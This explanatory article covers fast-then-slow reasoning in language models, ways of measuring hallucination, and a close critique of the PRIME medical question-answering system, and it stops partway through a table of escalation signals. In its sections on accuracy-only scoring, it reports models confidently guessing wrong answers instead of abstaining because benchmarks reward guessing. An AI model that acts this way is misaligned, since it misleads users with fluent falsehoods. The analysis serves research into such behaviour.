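# Fast-then-slow reasoning in language models and its effect on hallucination

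## Quick answers, slow reasoning and how hallucination is counted

Fast-then-slow reasoning is a way of organising a question-answering system around a large language model. The system first produces a quick answer. If that answer looks doubtful, the system withholds it and runs a slower procedure: long written reasoning, a comparison of several candidate answers, a search for documents, or a mixture of these. Designers hope to save money, since most questions never reach the slower stage, and to reduce hallucinations, which are falsehoods stated fluently and confidently. Researchers count hallucinations in several ways that do not agree, so whether a given system reduces them depends a good deal on the method used.

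### From a question to an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It answers "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" this way, without looking the name up. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until the network predicted a huge body of text well, and those weights hold whatever the model retains about the award. This stored information is the model's parametric memory, and in a closed-book test the model has only that memory to work from. A fast answer is one given immediately or after very little intermediate text, normally from parametric memory.

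A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. It helps because each token written becomes input for the next run of the network, so the model can work in steps and build on the results. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to reply with only the number. In ten trials it returned 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Part of the difficulty is that the network receives the word in chunks, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes long traces, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. R1's weights already contained the information it needed, and the trace put it into a usable form. A trace cannot produce a stranger's birthday if no training text gave the date.

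Retrieval can supply information missing from a model's weights. The system sends a query to a search engine or database and adds the returned documents to the model's input, so the next tokens depend on those documents as well as on its weights. Retrieval can still fail, for example when a page is out of date or a passage has no effect on the answer. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help when a model miscounts.

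A fast-then-slow system must decide which questions need slow reasoning. *Fast, Slow, and Tool-augmented Thinking for LLMs* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of such systems, splits this into two decisions, how long to reason and whether to rely on the model's own knowledge or use external resources. In its scheme, each decision compares a score with a threshold, and the score combines features such as the model's confidence or the difficulty of the question. Escalation means withholding the fast answer and reasoning slowly about the question instead, and the escalation signal is the quantity or judgement that determines whether this happens. Some products choose before producing any answer. According to Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 has a router that selects a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and the user's intent. Such a router has less information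 than a system that already has a fast answer.

The terms System 1, for quick and automatic thinking, and System 2, for slow and effortful thinking, come from psychology. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced them about a decade before Daniel Kahneman popularised them in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber adapted the book's title for a paper on a program that learned to play the board game Hex by combining a neural network's quick choice of move with a slow tree search. Later writers applied the terms to language models, calling direct answers System 1 and reasoning traces System 2. Psychologists still argue about whether the theory holds for people.

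### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything the source document does not support, even if it is true. As models began answering questions without a source document, it came to mean fluent content that is false about the world.

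These senses can conflict. Suppose the input states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that he is fictional and has none. The reply is a hallucination by the summariser's standard but correct by the open question-answerer's. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as true, which part of that the model can see, and which source prevails when two disagree. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. The choice of standard matters in practice for systems with retrieval, because an answer copied faithfully from an outdated page passes under one and fails under another.

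Here, a hallucination is a false statement of fact presented as true. In short-answer tests, it is a wrong answer given when the model could have abstained, for example by replying "I don't know". Some errors are not hallucinations, such as spelling mistakes and poor plans based on accurate beliefs. Abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly is also an error in a sense, but it doesn't give the user false information.

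The line between hallucination and computational error is not sharp. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscounted Ds as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt, though many people would call it a computational error. The difference matters for remedies because a longer reasoning trace fixes the miscount but cannot supply the missing birthday. A study in which slow reasoning improves performance on arithmetic or logic puzzles has shown that it reduces errors, but not yet that it reduces false statements about the world.

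### Three outcomes and one identity

The cleanest scoring scheme in common use comes from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test. A second language model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Every question lands in exactly one category, so

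$$\text{correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{abstained} = 100\%.$$

Hedging does little to improve a grade under this scheme. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect. The "wrong" category therefore includes a few false claims that the model made tentatively.

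From the three outcomes follows an identity that Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, use to analyse longer reasoning:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{error rate among answered questions}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. It can be higher because the model is wrong more often when it answers, or simply because it answers more often, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

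Suppose a hypothetical model is asked 100 questions. In fast mode, it gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. With longer thinking, it gets 44 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 21.

| Measure | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 40% | 44% |
| Wrong (hallucination rate) | 20% | 35% |
| Abstained | 40% | 21% |
| Answer rate | 60% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of answered questions | 33% | 44% |
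| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 63% |

An evaluation that reports only the first row shows a four-point improvement, even though the number of false answers rose by three quarters. Both factors in the identity increased. The share of questions answered rose from 60% to 79%, and the share of those answers that were wrong rose from 33% to 44%, so false answers went from 20% of all questions to 35%. The slow mode answered 19 more questions, for a net gain of 4 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues report similar behavior in real models.

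The last row of the table uses the other common denominator. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, defines its hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{partly correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{abstained}},$$

as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out. The formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but it behaves oddly as accuracy changes. Suppose the invented model learned more facts and moved from 40 right, 20 wrong and 40 abstentions to 70 right, 15 wrong and 15 abstentions. Users would meet fewer falsehoods, yet this rate would climb from 33% to 50%, because the pool of questions it missed had shrunk faster than the wrong answers had.

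Multiplying such a hallucination rate by one minus the accuracy gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly. The 81% can't be compared directly with a SimpleQA error rate, which measures a different quantity.

### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

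Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation of why models answer wrongly when they could abstain. The first part covers how false statements arise, and the second covers why they persist.

The first half concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random plausible falsehoods, and use the model as a judge: any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold counts as valid. The paper proves that

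$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the rate at which it misjudges the test. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce false ones. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn. Birthdays follow none, and each person has 364 wrong ones, which keeps the middle term small. A related theorem gives a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

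The rule fits earlier findings that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that do not exist, cites several studies that found this. Hallucination is still not inevitable, since a model that always abstained would never hallucinate. Such a model would, however, be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain on facts it has not learned well, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. When a benchmark measures accuracy, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of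 being right, while abstaining guarantees zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains false facts. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds no reliable answer.

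*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, journal version) reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% right, 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead despite its higher error rate. The researchers then ran GPT-5-mini again, with the same weights but an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit. Its abstentions fell to 1.5%, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. It answered nearly 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right.

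The mathematics establishes the best strategy for getting a high accuracy score. The further claim that hallucinations persist because developers pursue such scores is plausible but harder to prove. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of that claim, since OpenAI released a model that abstains on most of SimpleQA despite the incentive to guess.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. With a penalty of 1, the invented model scores 20 points in fast mode and 9 in slow mode. The two modes tie at a penalty of about 0.27. The slow mode scores higher when the penalty is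 smaller than that, and the fast mode scores higher when it is larger.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four models. Each model generated two answers, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. With no stated penalty for mistakes, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, and GPT-5 dropped from 0.49 to 0.42. When the researchers deducted a point for each mistake, the same GPT-5 responses scored 0.05 without the safeguard and 0.28 with it. Disagreement between answers can also trigger slow reasoning in a fast-then-slow system, and if that system abstains when in doubt, its score will likewise depend on whether mistakes are penalized. The researchers concede that the remedy is limited because people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask an assistant a question.

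### The tests, and what their scores leave out

The studies discussed later rely on a small set of tests. Several use multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, for example by finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace.

| Test | What it contains | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions, picked to be hard for GPT-4 | Correct, wrong or abstained |
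| TriviaQA | Quiz questions by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting documents | Exact match, F1 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | Share of truthful answers; a non-committal reply counts as truthful |
| HaluEval-QA | Questions with a true and a fabricated answer; the model must spot the fabrication | Accuracy of the judgement |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop questions on Wikipedia articles | Exact match, F1 |
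| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop questions from Wikipedia text and the Wikidata database | Exact match, F1 |
| MuSiQue | Questions of two to four hops, composed so that shortcuts fail | F1 |
| MedQA | Multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams | Accuracy |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Questions about obscure, entangled facts, with a fixed document collection to search | Accuracy |

Wei and colleagues (2024) described TriviaQA as saturated and estimated that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels, uneven topic coverage and near-duplicates in SimpleQA, and cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. HaluEval-QA measures whether a model can recognize fabrications in text it is shown, but a model that does this well may still produce its own.

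Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is the same string as a reference answer, after the scoring program strips out capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

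F1 scores correct answers with extra words more sensibly than exact match does, but it also gives partial credit to false answers. The recipient of the Rosenblatt award in 2010 was Michio Sugeno, and the answer "Professor Michio Sugeno" scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1. One SimpleQA question asks when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold, and the reference answer is October 23, 2018. The false answer "October 12, 2018" scores 0.67 on F1 because it shares two of three words with the reference, while "I don't know" scores 0.

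SimpleQA's "F-score" is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It does not measure shared words. It accounts for abstention only slightly. For the invented model, it falls only from 50 to 49 while the wrong answers rise from 20 to 35.

Multiple-choice exams such as MedQA don't show how a slow path affects the questions a model would leave unanswered if it could abstain. The model normally picks an option every time, so the answer rate is 100% and the hallucination rate is 100% minus the accuracy. A slow path that raises the score on such an exam therefore reduces wrong answers there by the same amount.

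## A complete system from question to answer: PRIME

PRIME (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is a fast-then-slow system modelled on Kahneman's two systems and tested mainly on medical exams of this kind. It has eight "agents", each a language model that has instructions for one job and passes its written output to the next. Two agents produce and check the fast answer. The other six make up the slow path, which includes a search for documents, and run only when the fast answer fails the check. The paper reports enough about the separate parts to show where the errors come from, including how often the system escalated to the slow path and how often it was wrong when it didn't.

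### The fast answer and the check on it

Here is an invented exam question. A 62-year-old man has taken simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for years. A week after he starts an antibiotic for a chest infection, his muscles ache and his urine turns dark. Which antibiotic is the most likely cause: (A) amoxicillin, (B) azithromycin, (C) clarithromycin or (D) doxycycline? The answer is clarithromycin, which blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up and damages muscle.

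The Quick Thinking Agent receives the question and returns a series of subquestions and their answers in a single output. The last subquestion combines the earlier ones to answer the original question. Here the agent might first attribute the symptoms to muscle damage from simvastatin, then recall that some antibiotics stop the body from clearing that drug. Its last subanswer might be that macrolides, a family of antibiotics, have this effect, that azithromycin is a macrolide, and that the answer is therefore B. Each step sounds reasonable, but clarithromycin is also a macrolide, and azithromycin barely affects the enzyme that clears simvastatin.

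PRIME's fast answer therefore comes with a short reasoning trace, drawn entirely from parametric memory, so it is not quite instant. The Reflection Agent needs this trace as input.

The Reflection Agent reads the subquestions and subanswers and decides whether to release the fast answer or escalate. It checks for key information left out of the trace, subanswers that don't follow from their subquestions, and unsupported conclusions. PRIME bases the decision on a written critique, whereas many other systems use a number, such as the probability of the answer's tokens. In the invented case, a good critique would point out that the last step gives no reason to prefer azithromycin to clarithromycin, and the question would go to the slow path. If a weaker critique missed this, the user would receive B.

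Tran and colleagues describe no search at this stage, so the agent has to judge the trace by its coherence and the model's existing knowledge. Suppose the trace had claimed that azithromycin blocks the enzyme more strongly than any other macrolide. That is false, but the reasoning built on it would still be coherent, and a model that made this error when writing the trace may well repeat it when checking.

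### The slow path

The slow path starts again from the original question. Its six agents work as follows.

| Agent | Receives | Returns | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The original question | Subquestions, each about one piece of knowledge | Which enzyme breaks down simvastatin? Which of the four antibiotics block it? |
| Search | The subquestions | Documents, for any subquestion that the model cannot answer from memory | Nothing for the enzyme, which the model knows; pages on drug interactions for the antibiotics |
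| Reading | The documents | A summary of the relevant facts | Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme strongly, azithromycin hardly at all |
| Hypothesis | The original question | A short case for each answer option | Four cases, including "azithromycin, because macrolides block the enzyme" |
| Integration | The hypotheses and the summary | A judgement on each hypothesis (supported, refuted or inconclusive), with the evidence added to those that survive | Clarithromycin supported, azithromycin refuted, the other two inconclusive because the summary does not mention them |
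| Decision | The original question and the surviving hypotheses | The final answer | C, clarithromycin |

Retrieval can fail at two points in this chain before any document reaches the model. The Planning Agent may not generate a question about the fact that matters, and the Search Agent may classify that fact as one the model can supply without a search. If the model gives a wrong answer about azithromycin with high confidence, a Search Agent that relies on that answer will not look the drug up.

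The Hypothesis Agent works from the question, before the evidence comes in at the next step. A multiple-choice exam makes this easier by supplying candidate answers, one of which is right. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen current models on medical exam questions with and without the answer options, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were missing. The study didn't test PRIME, so it is unknown how much its hypotheses would suffer without the options.

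### Scores against other systems

Tran and colleagues ran PRIME on two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They used three medical tests: MedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams), and the medical part of MMLU, a general exam benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Step-by-step" means the model wrote out its reasoning without documents, and Search-o1 is an earlier system that searches while it reasons.

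| Model and method | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step | 61.51 | 55.15 | 71.63 | 62.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Search-o1 | 73.13 | 62.13 | 79.16 | 71.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRIME | 76.91 | 67.49 | 83.56 | 75.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step-by-step | 76.51 | 68.28 | 81.36 | 75.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Search-o1 | 83.17 | 73.11 | 87.23 | 81.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PRIME | 87.51 | 78.94 | 92.74 | 86.39 |
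| GPT-4o | 85.55 | 74.71 | 90.45 | 83.57 |

PRIME beats Search-o1 by about five points on both models, and this is the most informative comparison in the table because both systems can search. The comparison with GPT-4o is less even. *RARE* (2024), on an earlier system from the same group, reports nearly identical figures for GPT-4o and labels them as step-by-step prompting. GPT-4o therefore worked from memory in one pass, while the Llama model had a document collection and up to eight agents. The result shows that a 70B model with that much help can outscore GPT-4o without it, which is useful for a hospital that wants to run its own model, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

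PRIME's 2.0-point lead over GPT-4o on MedQA is also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists GPT-4o at 88.2% on a different sample of 2,000 questions, which is higher than both PRIME's score and the 85.55% in the table. The Llama baseline may also be too low. The leaderboard lists Llama 3.1 70B at 84.8%, while *RARE* reports 76.7% for the same model with step-by-step prompting, close to the PRIME paper's 76.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the leaderboard and the PRIME paper agree to within about a point. If the 70B model can reach 85% with a different prompt, PRIME adds closer to 3 points than 11 to its MedQA score. Because the samples differ, this is only a reason for caution about the 11 points.

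PRIME's comparisons do not include *RARE* itself, although it would have been a strong rival. RARE searches through many possible chains of reasoning, including retrieval steps, and averaged 73.84% on the same three tests with Llama 3.1 8B, about two points below PRIME's 75.99%. With 70B models, the two systems are nearly level on MedQA, at 87.43% and 87.51%.

Three multi-hop tests give no answer options. Here the score is exact match, again in percent.

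| Model and method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one-step retrieval | 19.14 | 33.64 | 30.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Search-o1 | 30.37 | 63.33 | 41.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PRIME | 35.17 | 68.84 | 46.51 |
| GPT-4o | 33.91 | 64.51 | 45.94 |

PRIME is again about five points ahead of Search-o1. Its margin over GPT-4o ranges from 0.6 points on HotpotQA to 4.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but Tran and colleagues' table doesn't show whether GPT-4o had documents to read on these tests. If it had none, the margins are modest for a system that can look things up. These scores also don't measure hallucination rates. PRIME's answers failed to match the reference answer exactly on nearly 65% of MuSiQue questions, but some of them were surely correct and just worded differently, and its F1 score there was 48.81.

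These models are all old now. The top MedQA score on Vals AI's leaderboard was 96.5% in April 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the exam on new models because almost all of them score above 95%. If a model's fast answers are already 95% correct, a slow path has very little to correct on that exam. PRIME's results don't show whether its design still helps newer models on harder questions.

### What each part contributes

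To separate the contributions, Tran and colleagues ran cut-down versions of PRIME on 250 MedQA questions with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fast answer, check and slow path (all of PRIME) | 87.2 |
| Fast answer only | 80.4 |
| Slow path only, all six agents | 86.0 |
| Slow path without reading | 84.8 |
| Slow path without integration | 84.2 |
| Slow path without hypothesis and integration | 83.6 |
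| Slow path without reading and integration | 82.8 |
| Planning, search and decision only | 81.4 |
| Hypothesis and decision only | 80.6 |

The whole system answered 218 questions correctly, the slow path alone 215 and the fast answer alone 201. Tran and colleagues read the three-question gap between the first two as a benefit of combining the modes, but it could be chance. Even in the most favourable case, where the two versions disagreed on only three questions and the whole system got all three right, two equally good systems would produce such a one-sided split one time in four.

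Apart from random variation between runs, the whole system and the slow path alone can differ only on questions where the Reflection Agent released the fast answer. If the gap is real, the fast mode got three more of those questions right than the slow path would have. This is possible because slow reasoning sometimes leads a model to abandon a correct answer. But the safer reading is that escalating selectively did not reduce accuracy on these 250 questions, and it let many of them skip the slow path, which takes more computation.

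The 17-question gap between the fast answer alone and the whole system is much harder to attribute to luck. It is a net figure, because the slow path corrected some wrong fast answers and may have overturned some right ones. The gap could come from 17 corrections and no overturned answers, or from 25 corrections and 8 overturned answers. Without both counts, nobody can calculate the score of a hypothetical perfect switch that always picks whichever mode is right. That score would be at least 87.2%, since PRIME itself switches between the same two modes.

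The last row is the most informative of the partial slow paths. With no planning and no documents, the model proposes hypotheses from memory and picks one, and it scores 80.6%, practically the same as the fast answer. More deliberation over the same stored facts didn't help here. Tran and colleagues conclude that external knowledge is crucial, which is reasonable but incomplete. Planning, search and decision together reach only 81.4%, so giving the retrieved documents straight to the Decision Agent also helped very little. The score climbs only as the agents that summarise the documents and test hypotheses against them are added back. Each agent accounts for a handful of questions, so the order of the middle rows could easily change on another sample.

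The scores of 84.2%, 81.4% and 80.6% correspond to 210.5, 203.5 and 201.5 correct answers out of 250, which are not whole numbers. Averaging over two runs would produce such halves, but the table may also contain an error.

Tran and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of tokens each method generates. On the 70B model, PRIME is the most accurate method and generates far fewer tokens than Search-o1 or sampling many answers and taking a vote. Generated tokens are an incomplete measure of computational cost because they leave out the documents a model has to read. Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that passing work between so many agents adds delay and complexity.

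### Which answers escaped the check

The best evidence on the Reflection Agent comes from a separate test on Amboss, a question bank that medical students use to prepare for exams. Tran and colleagues took 100 questions from each of five difficulty levels and recorded which mode supplied the final answer.

| Difficulty | Fast answers released | Wrong among them | Questions escalated | Wrong among them |
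|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 88 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Easy | 82 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| Medium | 70 | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 22 | 50 | 18 |
| Very hard | 56 | 36 | 44 | 20 |
| All | 346 | 77 | 154 | 48 |

PRIME got 125 of the 500 questions wrong, and 77 of those errors were fast answers that the Reflection Agent had approved. These questions, about three in five of the errors, never reached the slow path, so better planning, retrieval or hypothesis testing would not have corrected them. Even if the slow path had answered every escalated question correctly, PRIME would still have been wrong on 15.4% of the test.

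Escalation becomes more common with difficulty up to the "hard" level, then drops from 50 questions to 44 at the "very hard" level, where the fast answers are least accurate. On the very hard questions, the Reflection Agent released 56 answers, of which 36 were wrong. Tran and colleagues are generous to the bottom row when they take the table as a sign that the agent correctly identifies when quick thinking is insufficient. On the hardest questions, the model may lack the knowledge to notice its own mistakes, though the table can't confirm this.

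The agent caught at most two thirds of the wrong fast answers. The exact share is unknown because the table doesn't show whether the fast answers to the 154 escalated questions were right or wrong. If all 154 were wrong, the fast mode made 231 errors and the agent caught 154 of them. Some of the 154 were probably right, which would make the true share lower. For the very hard questions alone, the same calculation gives at most 44 out of 80, or 55%.

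The two modes' accuracies within a row can't be compared directly, because the modes answered different questions. On the easy questions, released fast answers were right 93% of the time and slow answers 78% of the time, and Tran and colleagues suggest that deep reasoning is often unnecessary for straightforward tasks. But the Reflection Agent sent 18 of these questions to the slow path because their fast answers looked doubtful, so they were probably harder than the rest. The slow path got 14 of them right. The table is consistent with the fast answers having been right on 8 of the 18, in which case escalation gained six correct answers, or on 16, in which case it lost two.

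The same objection applies where the slow path looks better. It got 55% of very hard questions right, against 36% for the released fast answers, but the difference might come from the mode or from how the questions were selected. For a fair comparison, both modes would have to answer all 500 questions. In the MedQA ablation, both modes answered all 250 questions, and the slow path was ahead by 14.

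### Expert ratings and anchoring

Tran and colleagues also asked two medical experts, who had both passed the US licensing exam, to judge individual agents' outputs on 100 MedQA questions. The experts marked each output correct or incorrect and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Agent | Outputs rated correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Reflection | 91 |
| Planning | 96 |
| Search | 94 |
| Reading | 93 |
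| Hypothesis | 82 |
| Integration | 84 |
| Decision | 87 |

The Reflection Agent's 91% is less impressive than it looks, because fast answers on MedQA are right about 80% of the time, and an agent that approved everything would therefore be right on about 80 questions in 100. More of the fast answers to the Amboss questions are wrong, and at the hardest level the agent approved a wrong answer in at least 36 decisions out of 100.

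The agents that find and summarise information did well, while the two that form and test hypotheses were rated lowest. This fits a limitation that Tran and colleagues admit. In their error analysis, the model was often "anchored to its initial hypotheses" and failed to update them even when the evidence contradicted them. They don't report how often this happened. In the invented case, the Reading Agent could return a good summary about clarithromycin, and the Integration Agent could still wrongly endorse azithromycin because the hypothesis about macrolides sounded right.

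The ratings also suggest that the system reaches some correct answers through bad reasoning. If the six slow agents made errors independently, only about half of all questions would get through the chain without an error, yet the slow path picks the right option 86% of the time. Errors may well cluster on the same difficult questions, which would leave more chains free of errors. Still, the experts faulted 18% of the hypotheses, more than the slow path's 14% error rate on its own MedQA sample. Exam scores count only the final choice, so they don't reflect false statements in an explanation that a doctor might read and act on.

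### Fewer errors, and the claim about hallucination

Tran and colleagues claim in several places that PRIME reduces hallucinations, and they credit the retrieved evidence. They report accuracy on multiple-choice exams, exact match and F1 on the multi-hop tests, and the expert ratings, but they did not measure hallucination separately.

The claim holds in a narrow sense on a multiple-choice exam with no way to abstain. Wrong answers on the 250 MedQA questions fell from 49 (19.6%) with the fast answer alone to 32 (12.8%) with the whole system. These figures don't cover the explanations that came with the answers. The group already had a scorer for explanations, but PRIME's published results don't include such a score. The scorer, which is part of *RARE*, splits a chain of reasoning into single statements, searches for evidence on each one and calculates the share that the evidence supports.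 In a small trial, its ratings matched those of two medical experts about 85% of the time.

Exams also guarantee that an answer exists. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) points out that exam questions assume the information supplied is enough to choose, whereas a patient's records or test results may leave the decision open. PRIME's Integration Agent can mark a hypothesis as inconclusive when the evidence is thin, but the Decision Agent then ranks the hypotheses and picks the best one, with no option to answer "I don't know."

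The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a mistake. Under that rule, the 56 fast answers that PRIME released on the very hard Amboss questions would score minus 16, with 20 correct and 36 wrong. The 44 escalated answers would score plus 4, bringing PRIME's total to minus 12. Abstaining on all 100 questions would score zero.

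## Deciding when to escalate

PRIME escalates when a written critique finds fault with the fast answer. The critique doesn't test whether the slow path will get the question right. Escalation helps only if it does, and PRIME's slow path failed on nearly half of the very hard questions it received.

### The net-gain rule

If both modes get an escalated question right, or both get it wrong, the system has paid for the slow path and gained nothing. Only the wrong fast answers it corrects and the right ones it overturns change the score. On a test of $N$ questions where the system always answers,

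$$\text{system accuracy} = \text{fast accuracy} + \frac{\text{corrected} - \text{overturned}}{N}.$$

Nobody knows beforehand which questions will fall into which group, so the decision has to rest on probabilities. Let $p_f$ be the chance that the fast answer to a question is right and $p_s$ the chance that the slow answer would be. Let $c$ be the cost of a slow call, measured in correct answers, so that $c = 0.05$ means one more correct answer is worth 20 slow calls. The system should escalate when

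$$p_s - p_f > c.$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is optimal for a cascade, a chain of models in which one model either answers or defers to another that uses more compute.

Escalation helps most where slow reasoning would most improve the chance of a correct answer, which may not be where the model is least certain. Suppose a model's guess at an obscure scientist's birthday has a 10% chance of being right, and reasoning longer without looking anything up would raise that to 12%. On a four-step calculation, the fast answer has a 60% chance of being right and the slow one 90%. A system that escalates its least certain answer would choose the birthday and gain 0.02 correct answers on average, instead of the 0.3 it would gain by escalating the calculation. If the slow path included a search engine, the birthday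 might be the better choice, so whether to escalate an answer also depends on the tools the system has.

Most systems ignore $p_s$ and escalate whenever confidence in the fast answer falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the optimal rule if ranking questions by $p_f$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p_f - p_s$, as it does when the slow path is equally reliable on every question. Thresholding can fail when the slow path is good only on some questions, such as a search over a document collection that covers only certain topics. It can also fail when the reference answers are noisy, because the system then wastes slow calls on questions where neither mode can reliably match them, or when live questions differ from those used to set the threshold.

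Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, derive a related identity for comparing an escalation rule with random escalation at the same rate. Let $D$ be +1 for a question that the slow path would correct, −1 for one it would overturn and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the rule} - \text{expected accuracy of random escalation} = \text{Cov}(\mathbf{1}[\text{escalated}],\, D).$$

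An escalation rule beats random escalation only to the extent that the questions it selects gain more from slow reasoning than the average question does. A signal could predict wrong fast answers very well and still add nothing if slow reasoning also fails on those questions.

### Six kinds of signal

No system can observe $p_s - p_f$ directly, so each relies on something it can compute.

| Signal | Source | Extra cost | Typical failure |
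|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only classifier | A small model that reads the question | Very low; needs no fast answer | Has no information about the particular answer |
| Token log-probability or logit margin | The model's own scores for the tokens it wrote | Almost none, where the provider exposes them | Reacts to wording as well as to missing knowledge |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | Several more generations, plus comparisons | A repeated error looks certain |
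| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | A few tokens, or another call | Usually far too high |
| Hidden-state probe | A classifier on the network's internal activity | Low in use; needs training data and open weights | May not transfer to other kinds of question |
| Self-critique | A review written by the model | Another generation | Relies on the knowledge that produced the error |

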